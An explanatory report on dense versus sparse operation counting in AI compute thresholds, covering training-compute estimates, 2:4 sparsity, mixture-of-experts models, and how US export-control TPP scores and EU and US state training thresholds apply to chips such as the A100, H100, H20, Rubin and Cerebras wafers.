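# Dense and sparse operation counting in AI compute thresholds

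## Operations, zeros and the two kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a number in a law or regulation that determines whether extra rules apply to a computer chip or an AI model. US export controls set thresholds for how fast a chip can calculate. The European Union's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York set them for the total number of calculations used to train a model. One practical advantage of counting calculations is that a developer can estimate the total before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

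Counting operations has become harder because chips can now skip multiplications by zero, and many models run only some of their parts on any given piece of text. Engineers call a calculation dense when the hardware performs every operation in it, and sparse when the hardware skips some. Anyone applying a threshold to a sparse calculation has to decide whether to count the skipped operations. The two counts commonly differ by a factor of two for a chip and can differ by much more for a model.

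### Operations, counts and rates

An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation. Floating point is the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. The US state laws also count operations on integers (whole numbers).

A neural network stores a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of its arithmetic consists of multiplying a weight by an incoming number and adding the product to a running total, a pair of steps called a multiply-accumulate. A chip may perform both steps at once, but by convention a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations because it contains one multiplication and one addition. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) gives this reason for the factor of two in its formulas, and *BARTER* (2026), a paper on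 training networks with many zero weights, uses the same factor.

*Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of the conventional two, and notes that its figures are therefore about half the true number. If a large language model's operations were counted this way, 1.4 × 10^25 would be reported as 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's legal threshold of 10^25.

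FLOP is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Writers often use "FLOPS" for either, and only the context shows which they mean. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) gives a peak dense rate of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for NVIDIA's A100, a chip for AI work. At that rate, one A100 would carry out about 2.7 × 10^19 operations in a day and need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

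Real training runs use thousands of chips, which run well below their peak rate. Utilisation is the share of that peak they achieve. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) allows developers to calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak rate per chip and the utilisation. An error in the peak rate can therefore carry over into the operation count.

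### Why training takes six operations per parameter per token

Language models learn from text split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token, the network makes a prediction in a forward pass, and a backward pass then calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction.

In the forward pass, a layer with an *m* × *n* weight matrix *W* turns *n* input numbers, *x*, into *m* output numbers, *y* = *Wx*. Each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations.

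The backward pass starts from *g*, a list of *m* numbers that record how the error would change with each output of the layer. The computer has to derive two things from it:

- The error signal for the layer before. This is *g* multiplied by the same grid with rows and columns exchanged. Each weight again takes part in one multiply-accumulate, for two operations.
- The correction for each weight. For the weight in row *i* and column *j*, the computer multiplies entry *i* of *g* by entry *j* of *x* and adds the product to a running total over all the tokens in the batch. That is another two operations per weight.

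Training takes six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The 2016 work on convolutional networks applies the same reasoning to images, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses it to estimate that a full training pass takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass. Adjusting the weights at the end of a batch takes a few more operations per weight, but these are negligible because a batch holds so many tokens.

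Multiplying by the number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *D* gives the standard estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

The European Commission offers this formula only for "some dense" large language models, and that caution is right. The formula omits part of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in its context, because that part multiplies numbers that are not parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) itemises a language model's operations module by module. By its formula, the omitted part adds about 6% to the operations that use parameters in a dense layer 4,096 numbers wide with a context of 2,048 tokens.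 With a context of 131,072 tokens, the omitted part is four times as large as the operations that use parameters.

The Commission's test for when the shortcut is safe does not detect this, because practically every language model passes it. The test requires the model to have far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Whether the shortcut is safe depends instead on how long the context is relative to the width of the layers.

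### How 2:4 sparsity skips zeros

NVIDIA introduced circuits for 2:4 structured sparsity with its Ampere generation of chips, which includes the A100. In this pattern, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA describe the mechanism. Software stores two values from each group of four, each with a two-bit label that gives its position in the group, so four 16-bit weights take 36 bits instead of 64. The inputs stay uncompressed. When the chip multiplies, it uses the labels to select the inputs that match the stored weights and skips the rest.

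A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the results, is the smallest case that shows the effect. Suppose the eight weights, in two groups of four, are 0, 3, −1, 0 and 2, 0, 0, 5, and the matching inputs are 7, 4, 2, 1 and 3, 6, 8, 1. A dense calculation takes eight multiplications and eight additions into a running total, or 16 operations, and gives 21. The compressed form stores the first group as 3 and −1 with positions 1 and 2 (counting from zero), and the second as 2 and 5 with positions 0 and 3. The chip selects the inputs at those positions, which are 4 and 2 in the first group and 3 and 1 in the second. It then computes 12 − 2 + 6 + 5, which is also 21, in four multiplications and four additions, or 8 operations.

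The saving is always half. If a group holds three zeros, the format still stores two values, one of them a zero, and the chip multiplies by that zero as it would by any other value.

Of a vendor's two peak rates, the sparse one counts skipped operations as if the chip had done them. For 16-bit numbers, the A100 has a dense rate of 312 trillion operations per second and a sparse rate of 624 trillion, but its multiplying circuits do no more work per second in sparse mode. The sparse rate is also a maximum. In NVIDIA's own measurements, only large matrices came close to a twofold speed-up.

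Developers have to impose the pattern on a model's weights. Mishra and colleagues recommend training the model densely, setting the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero, and then repeating the training with those zeros fixed. Developers accept the extra training so that the finished model runs faster.

### How expert routing leaves parameters idle

A mixture-of-experts model saves operations in a different way, by using only some of its weights on each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. Some of the blocks of weights in a mixture-of-experts model exist in many versions, called experts. A small component called a router (or gate) scores each expert's relevance to the token, and only the few highest-scoring experts run, as Abnar and colleagues describe. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, while its active parameters are those it uses on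 one token, which include the chosen experts and the parts that every token passes through.

Suppose a layer has 8 experts with one million parameters each, and 2 of them run on each token. The 2 million active parameters take 4 million operations per token in the forward pass and 12 million in a full training pass. If all 8 experts ran, the training pass would take 48 million. If each token arrives as a list of 1,024 numbers, the router needs 8,192 weights. Abnar and colleagues assume 14 operations per router weight, so the router adds about 115,000 operations, or 1% of the experts' 12 million.

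The six idle experts hold ordinary weights, not zeros, and may be used for the next token, so every expert normally gets its share of training over a whole run. The term "sparsity" can obscure this because it is used for both idle experts and zero weights. Abnar and colleagues would call the layer 75% sparse because three-quarters of its experts are idle for each token, though it need not contain any zeros. In the NVIDIA paper, "50% sparsity" means that half the weights are zero.

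Routing appeals to developers because it lets a model store more without calculating more. Abnar and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of training operations, models with a larger share of idle experts predicted text better, provided the total number of parameters could grow. Their training runs used at most 10^21 operations, a hundredth of the lowest threshold in EU guidance, and their analysis did not account for memory use or communication between chips.

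### Zeros without a pattern

Zeros can also appear anywhere in a list of numbers. Developers can often remove far more weights when they can choose which ones to remove. Mishra and colleagues cite a network that lost nearly 12 in every 13 of its parameters without becoming less accurate.

A GPU such as the A100 gains almost nothing from zeros scattered among a model's weights. Its circuits work on whole blocks of numbers at once, and to skip the zeros it has to look up the position of each remaining weight and fetch inputs from irregular places in memory. The position labels can take twice as much space as the 8-bit weights they describe. Even when 95% of the weights are zero, skipping them can leave the speed almost unchanged or reduce it. Developers therefore usually let the GPU multiply by the zeros, and each of those multiplications counts as an operation performed.

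Other hardware and software can skip zeros wherever they fall, so the operation count depends on the values themselves. For example, five of the eight weights 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 are zero, but the first group has three non-zero values, which breaks the 2:4 rule. A chip limited to that pattern has to treat the list as dense and perform 16 operations. A chip that skips every zero weight performs 6, or fewer if it also skips zeros among the inputs. This count can't be calculated in advance from the model's design, unlike the counts for 2:4 sparsity or expert routing.

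### Three ways to count the same work

Performed operations are those the hardware carried out. Dense-equivalent operations are those the same matrix calculations would have required if the hardware had not skipped any zeros. They exclude experts that never ran. An all-parameter count is the number of operations a training run would have required if every token had used every parameter the model stores.

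The dot product under 2:4 sparsity has 8 performed operations and 16 dense-equivalent ones. For the layer with 8 experts, one token's training pass takes 12 million operations (excluding the router) on both measures, because no zeros are skipped, and 48 million on the all-parameter count. If the experts have 2:4 weights and the chip exploits them only in the forward pass, that pass drops from 4 million operations to 2 million, and the performed count falls to 10 million. The dense-equivalent count stays at 12 million and the all-parameter count at 48 million.

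### The thresholds in late 2026

The main chip threshold, in entry 3A090 of the US export-control list, is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept that definition of TPP but amended the licensing rules. Since January 2026, applications to export chips to China and Macau can get case-by-case review, instead of the previous presumption of denial, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

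The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two compute thresholds for training. The 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, while the 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act itself. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that October, says the amendment was meant to address missing standards and the set-up of national governance. Neither aim is a reason to expect new thresholds, but a developer close to a current threshold should check the amended text.

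California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* sets the same threshold, effective 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists as starting in 2027.

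| Rule | What it measures | Line | Effect of reaching or passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Peak rate of a chip | TPP of 4,800 | The chip falls under the advanced-chip controls |
| EU guidelines | Operations used in training | 10^23 | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if it also generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | 10^25 | Creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
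| California and New York laws | Operations used in training | 10^26 | Makes a general-purpose model a "frontier model" |

A TPP score and a training total have different units, so 4,800 and 10^25 are not comparable. Counting skipped operations also affects them differently. Using a vendor's sparse rate instead of the dense rate doubles a chip's TPP. For a model, the change depends on how many experts are inactive. If a whole model had the proportions of the 8-expert layer, a training run that performed 4 × 10^24 operations would have an all-parameter count of 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

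## Rating a chip under the US export rule

To find out whether US controls cover an AI chip, an exporter checks it against Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, added the current scoring method to this entry in October 2023. A commenter had complained that the first version, from a year earlier, was too complex for most companies to follow, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the new text would simplify the calculation. The score is now a short multiplication, and the hard part is taking the right number from the chip's data sheet.

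### From the data sheet to a score

An exporter can work out a chip's TPP and its classification in seven steps:

1. Find the manufacturer's peak rate for each number format the chip can multiply, in trillions of operations per second.
2. Read the footnotes to see whether the rate assumes sparsity.
3. If it does, use the dense rate instead. Where the data sheet has only a sparse rate, and the vendor puts it at twice the dense one, divide by two.
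4. Multiply the dense rate by the bit length of the format.
5. Repeat this for every format and keep the highest result, which is the TPP.
6. Divide the TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies, in square millimetres, to get the performance density.
7. Compare both numbers with the limits in 3A090.

NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100, illustrates the first five steps. The data sheet for the version that mounts directly on a server board has a "with sparsity" footnote on every matrix rate except the 64-bit one. Rates in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

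| Format | Advertised rate | Dense rate | Bit length | Dense rate × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| TF32, stored in 32 bits | 989 | 494.5 | 32 | 15,824 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit floating point or integer | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Most of the formats give the same score because a format half as wide usually runs twice as fast. The figure 1,979 is both the chip's sparse rate at 16 bits and its dense rate at 8 bits. Multiplying the sparse rate by 16 gives 31,664, double the correct score.

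Misapplying the official formula can also produce the same wrong answer. The formula defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. Data sheets normally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so their rates already correspond to 2 × MacTOPS. Entering the H100's dense 8-bit rate as MacTOPS doubles it a second time and again gives 31,664.

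The bit length is that of the wider input to the multiplication, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit values gives a bit length of 8. Chips often keep the running total in a wider format, but this does not affect the bit length.

An exporter has to add up the scores of all the processing units on a chip, but the notes to 3A090 do not define a processing unit. Besides its matrix circuits, the H100 has ordinary arithmetic circuits that perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The usual TPP figure of 15,832 leaves them out. Including them would add 2,144 points, for a total of 17,976. Whether to include them matters more for a chip close to a limit, where a few trillion extra operations per second could change the classification.

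### The highest claim and the dense-matrix note

Two of the technical notes from October 2023 appear to conflict. Under note 2, the rate is "assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims" in a manual or brochure. (The published text has "annual", evidently a slip for "a manual".) For the H100 at 8 bits, the highest claimed rate is 3,958. Under note 3, the TPP values for chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices are "the values for processing of dense matrices", so the correct rate is 1,979.

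Note 3 has to limit note 2. A manufacturer's sparse rate is higher than its dense rate, so note 3 would never change a score if the highest claim always applied. Together, the notes require the highest rate the manufacturer claims for dense work. An exporter still has to use the best format and the fastest advertised configuration, but ignores any gain from skipped zeros.

The wording of note 3 is slightly circular. It applies to chips "specified by 3A090", but an exporter must calculate a chip's TPP to know whether 3A090 specifies it. If the note were read literally, an exporter would have to use the sparse rate to bring some chips into the entry, then use the dense rate and find them outside it. The sensible reading is that the note applies to any chip being assessed.

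A manufacturer also cannot lower a chip's score just by publishing a low figure. The first sentence of Note 2 requires the maximum rate theoretically possible, and the manufacturer's claim comes second, as an assumption about what that maximum is. If the chip's circuits and clock speed imply a higher dense rate than the brochure does, the first sentence supports using the higher rate.

The dense-matrix note applies only to 3A090. Entry 3A991 has a much lower threshold, covering chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, and its notes in the 2023 text define the rate as a theoretical peak without mentioning sparsity. A small chip with a dense rate of 5 trillion and a sparse rate of 10 trillion could therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on which rate is counted. The consequences are milder because 3A991 carries far lighter restrictions than 3A090.

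### How vendors state their peaks

Vendors differ in which rate they put first. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet gives a sparse rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which readers must halve to get the dense rate of 989.5 trillion. For its MI325X, AMD gives a dense rate of 1,307.4 trillion at 16 bits and lists the sparse rate of 2,614.9 trillion separately. Someone who compares NVIDIA's 1,979 with AMD's 1,307.4 will wrongly conclude that the H100 is faster.

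Google's specifications for its AI chips, called TPUs, list one peak rate per number format, with no higher rate for 2:4 sparsity. Its Ironwood chip has a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,912. TPUs also contain units called SparseCores, but these speed up look-ups in very large tables, so they are no reason to halve the matrix rate.

Halving the advertised sparse rate reliably gave the dense rate for NVIDIA's chips until the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's. NVIDIA sells two racks of 72 Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the newer GB300, and advertises the same sparse 4-bit rate for both, 1,440 quadrillion operations per second. The dense rate is 720 quadrillion for the GB200 and 1,080 quadrillion for the GB300. That is 10,000 trillion and 15,000 trillion per chip, and multiplying by 4 bits gives TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000. Halving the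 sparse rate would give 40,000 for both. The GB300's chips also have a TPP of only 40,000 at 8 bits, so the exporter must use the 4-bit rate to find their maximum. Both chips are far above every limit, but halving could misclassify a smaller chip with the same ratio of dense to sparse rates.

### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid by dividing the work among smaller chips. Four chips with a TPP of 2,250 each have a combined TPP of 9,000, although each is well below 4,800. Entry 3A090 therefore also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by "applicable die area". A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. If each of the four chips had a 200-square-millimetre die, its performance density would be 11.25, and the entry would cover the chip.

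The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, whose raised structure is typical of advanced manufacturing processes. It excludes memory stacks beside the processor, even those in the same package. Including their area would understate the density.

Entry 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors. Paragraph a covers the more powerful or denser chips, and paragraph b covers a band below them. This table combines the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres.

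| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The entry covers chips for other uses, such as gaming, only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. The 2023 rule also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for which some of those chips are eligible.

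The A100 narrowly exceeds both main limits. Its dense 16-bit rate of 312 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 4,992, and its die of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04. Slowing it by 5% would bring the TPP to about 4,742 and the density to 5.74, but paragraph b would still cover it.

The density limits make it almost impossible for a single-die chip to avoid the middle band. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get its density below 1.6, and standard chip-making equipment can print only about 858 in one exposure. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 only has to keep its density under 3.2, which takes about 750 square millimetres. The most powerful single-die chip that avoids the band is therefore a very large one with a TPP slightly below 2,400.

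### Chips designed to fall below the limits

NVIDIA's H20, a reduced version of the H100 for the Chinese market, fits that description closely. Its dense 8-bit rate is 296 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Using the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.91, too low for either paragraph. The H20 shares much of its silicon with the H100, whose TPP is nearly seven times as high.

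Although the H20 scored below the 3A090 threshold, the US government told NVIDIA in April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. The grounds included the chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained language model.

NVIDIA had redesigned its chips to fit the rules before. The October 2022 version of 3A090 covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in AI calculation speed but had slower links. The Bureau dropped the link-speed condition in 2023, which brought both chips under the entry.

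The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, falls under the limit only because of the dense-matrix note. NVIDIA advertises 2,375 trillion operations per second, which is a sparse rate at 4 bits. The dense rate is half of that, 1,187.5 trillion, and multiplying it by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 4,750. The ordinary RTX 5090, with an advertised rate of 3,352 trillion, has a TPP of 6,704. NVIDIA thus brought the Chinese version to about 1% below the limit.

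The card's status also depends on its market. Its die measures about 750 square millimetres, so its density is 6.33, above the 5.92 at which a data-centre chip enters paragraph a. If NVIDIA had designed or marketed the same chip for data centres, paragraph a would have covered it despite its TPP of 4,750. The card also helps clarify the phrase "processing units". Its TPP is only 50 points below the limit, and counting a graphics chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits would add many times that, so NVIDIA's design makes sense only if the score excludes those circuits.

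### How much speed the dense score leaves out

In practice, 2:4 sparsity less than doubles a chip's speed, so a dense score leaves out less than half of the speed a buyer gets. Only large matrices come close to a doubling, and a model also does work that the pattern cannot speed up. In attention, for instance, the chip multiplies numbers it has just calculated, and those do not normally have two zeros in every four.

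The gain for a whole model depends on how much of its running time goes into multiplications by pruned weights. If that share is *f*, and those multiplications become *s* times as fast, the whole model runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

If pruned weights account for 60% of a model's running time and the chip handles them 1.6 times as fast, the whole model runs about 1.29 times as fast. Even if the chip handled them fully twice as fast, the whole model would run only about 1.43 times as fast.

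When a chatbot writes one token at a time for a few users, its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read weights from memory, and the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Pruning still helps because the compressed weights take less space. The chip can read them up to 1.78 times as fast at 16 bits, and up to 1.6 times as fast at 8 bits, where four weights shrink from 32 bits to 20. This gain does not come from the higher arithmetic rate that NVIDIA advertises.

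All these gains also require a model pruned to the pattern, and the sparse circuits do not speed up the dense training run that comes before pruning. The dense rate is the better measure of these chips for a rule about who can train advanced models, though it understates the performance some users can get when running a finished model.

### If sparse rates counted

Removing the dense-matrix note without changing the limits would double the scores of most recent NVIDIA and AMD chips. The 2026 ceiling in the last column is a TPP of 21,000, the limit for case-by-case review of exports to China.

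| Chip | TPP with dense rate | TPP with sparse rate | Effect of counting the sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,736 | Moves from outside the entry into 3A090.b |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 9,500 | Moves from outside the entry into 3A090.a |
| A100 | 4,992 | 9,984 | Stays in 3A090.a, below the 2026 ceiling |
| H200 | 15,832 | 31,664 | Stays in 3A090.a, but exceeds the 2026 ceiling |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 41,837 | Stays in 3A090.a, but exceeds the 2026 ceiling |

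The H20 would narrowly miss paragraph a, with a TPP of 4,736, just below the 4,800 threshold, and a density of 5.82. Doubling its score would change its classification less than one might expect.

Counting sparse rates would tighten the rule only for chips with sparse circuits, while halving every limit would tighten it for all chips. Under sparse counting, a chip that performs 2,375 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second and cannot skip zeros would score 9,500, the same as the RTX 5090D, although it could run an unpruned model up to twice as fast. A manufacturer could also halve a chip's score by disabling 2:4 sparsity, and most buyers would lose little.

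One weakness of the dense rule is that a designer can improve zero skipping without raising a chip's TPP. Another is that the rule gives no method for rating a chip whose dense rate is unclear, a problem that arises with NVIDIA's Rubin generation. For chips with a fixed 2:4 mode and a published dense rate, though, the current note gives a more useful ranking than the vendors' largest numbers would.

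### The rule in late 2026

The scoring method has stayed the same through several changes in licensing policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 with the same formula, limits and dense-matrix note.

The January 2026 policy on US exports to China and Macau relies on the same notes, so its TPP ceiling of 21,000 is also a dense figure. It corresponds to 1,312.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips the policy covers. *BIS Reverses Course*, by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, gives the H200's dense 16-bit rate as 989.5 trillion operations per second and its TPP as 15,832, the same as the H100's. Introl rounds the MI325X's rate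 to 1,300 trillion and gets a TPP of 20,800. AMD's unrounded figure of 1,307.4 trillion gives 20,918, so a clock speed 0.4% higher would put the chip over the ceiling.

The policy also requires a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has 4,800 and the MI325X about 6,000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* links higher bandwidth to training larger models, using chips more efficiently and running mixture-of-experts designs. The H20 had shown that TPP has gaps, and the bandwidth limit covers some of them. Re-exports from other countries to China still face a presumption of denial, and a product's shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

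An independent US laboratory has to confirm the chip's specifications, including its TPP, before each shipment, though it may test a sample from the batch. A benchmark can prove that a chip exceeds the TPP ceiling of 21,000, but because TPP is a theoretical peak, a low result may only mean that the software was slow. To confirm that the MI325X is below the ceiling, a laboratory would also have to check its clock speed and the number of active circuits, and switch sparsity off in any test.

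The newest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the US, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. It also restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, using a threshold that sums TPP across many chips. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), does not include a new definition of TPP among the four main changes it lists. But the rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, so an exporter with a borderline chip should use the current text of the entry.

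The November rule also changes who can rely on a data sheet. A company that manufactures or packages an advanced logic chip for someone else has to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. Under the February 2025 text, the company could overcome this presumption with a statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from a designer the Bureau had approved or authorised. It could also show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A factory can estimate that number without a dense or sparse operation count, by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process.

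According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule narrows these options for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Shortly after the rule took effect, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, and smartphone, television and car chips were among those at risk (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Such a chip may score far below 1,600, but the factory can no longer ship it based on the designer's data sheet alone.

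## Rating chips built to skip zeros

The dense-matrix note in entry 3A090 covers chips "that provide processing of both sparse and dense matrices". It suits the A100 and H100, which have a fixed 2:4 sparsity mode and a published dense rate. Some other chips create zeros while they run, skip zeros in any position, or do no arithmetic until a signal arrives. Their advertised rates can be ten or more times their dense rates, and some vendors do not publish a dense rate.

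### NVIDIA's Rubin

For Rubin, the 2026 successor to Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 4-bit rates of 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion operations per second) for inference, which means running a finished model, and 35 petaflops for training. The footnotes identify the inference rate as a "sparse specification" and the training rate as a "dense specification". The TPP is therefore based on the training rate, and is 35,000 trillion operations per second × 4 bits, or 140,000. Using the inference rate would give 200,000, and halving that rate, as one could with older NVIDIA chips, would give 100,000.

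The dense 8-bit floating-point rate of 17.5 petaflops also gives a TPP of 140,000, while the 16-bit rate of 4 petaflops gives 64,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,000. An exporter who used only the integer rate would understate the chip's TPP by a factor of 70.

On earlier NVIDIA chips, developers had to prune a model's weights in advance to use the sparse circuits. Rubin can also impose the 2:4 pattern on numbers it has just calculated. In attention, the softmax function turns the tokens' relevance scores into proportions, which the model uses to blend information from the tokens. In a July 2026 technical article, NVIDIA describes how Rubin calculates the scores densely and then compresses them into 2:4 form. Softmax and the multiplication after it use only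 the remaining scores, and the rest of the model receives the result in the usual dense format.

Suppose four tokens have scores of 2, −1, 0.5 and −3. Softmax would turn these into proportions of about 78%, 4%, 17% and 1%. If the chip keeps only the two largest scores, the proportions become about 82% and 18%. The discarded tokens held less than 5% of the total, but more than zero, so the answer changes slightly, whereas skipping a weight that is already zero doesn't change it.

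ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference in August, adds that this "adaptive sparsity" also works in the layers around attention. NVIDIA said that most models need no changes or retraining, and that users turn the feature on with a software flag. It also said that softmax and the multiplication that follows run about twice as fast with the feature on. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, accuracy with sparsity stayed close to the dense results.

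The note explains dense processing as processing "without sparsity", and NVIDIA calls the 50-petaflop rate sparse. The argument that the rate is dense because both the input matrix and the result are dense is therefore weak. But adaptive sparsity weakens a practical reason for ignoring sparse rates, that few buyers had a suitably pruned model. A Rubin buyer who wants to run a model may only need to set the flag. For training, NVIDIA advertises 35 petaflops.

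Both scores are far above every limit for a single chip, so the choice does not affect a full Rubin's classification. It would affect a cut-down version with the same ratio of sparse to dense rates. If a data-centre version used one or two full-size dies and had a dense TPP between 3,360 and 4,800, it would fall under 3A090.b on the dense rate and 3A090.a on the sparse one. With a dense TPP between 14,700 and 21,000, it would meet the TPP condition for case-by-case review of exports to China only on the dense rate. (It would also need much less memory bandwidth than Rubin has.)

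The difference also grows when exporters add up the TPP of several chips. Licence applicants must give the total TPP of the chips in each item they export, according to the copy of the export regulations at CustomsMobile (checked in August 2026), which refers them to the notes in 3A090. For a rack of 72 Rubins, the total is 10.08 million at the dense rate and 14.4 million at the sparse rate.

### Cerebras' wafer-sized chips

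Cerebras makes processors that each occupy most of a silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. The weights of a large model sit in separate memory units and stream onto the wafer. The system sends only the nonzero weights, and each one triggers a multiplication in the cores that need it, so the zeros can fall anywhere. heise online's *For super AI supercomputers* reports that Cerebras promotes this ability to benefit from "unstructured sparsity".

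The newest version, the WSE-3 Turbo, came out in August 2026. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* advertises 250 petaflops for it, without mentioning sparsity or number format. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) labels the same figure as sparse and 16-bit, and The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives a dense rate of 25 petaflops. The TPP is therefore 400,000, but an exporter who used the advertised figure would get 4 million.

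The original WSE-3 is advertised at 125 petaflops, but its dense rate is less certain. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that Cerebras assumed an eightfold gain from sparsity, which makes the dense rate 15.6 petaflops and the TPP 250,000. The Next Platform instead divides the advertised rate by ten, which gives 12.5 petaflops and a TPP of 200,000. The Turbo is reportedly the same chip at twice the clock speed, so its dense rate of 25 petaflops supports the lower figure.

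The hardware points to a higher one. The previous chip, the WSE-2, performed 7.5 petaflops at 16 bits, according to Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. The WSE-3 has 5.9% more cores, and The Next Platform reports that each handles eight 16-bit numbers at once instead of four. At an unchanged clock speed, that would give about 15.9 petaflops. The Next Web cites an estimate of 1.4 billion clock cycles per second for the WSE-3. If each of its 900,000 cores completes eight multiply-accumulates per cycle, the rate is

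900,000 × 8 × 2 × 1.4 × 10^9 ≈ 20.2 petaflops

and the TPP is about 323,000. Using 8-bit integers would not change this, because Lockwood lists 16 of them per core per cycle, twice as many numbers at half the length. Since TPP uses the maximum rate theoretically possible, an exporter could not safely choose the lowest of these figures without knowing the real clock speed.

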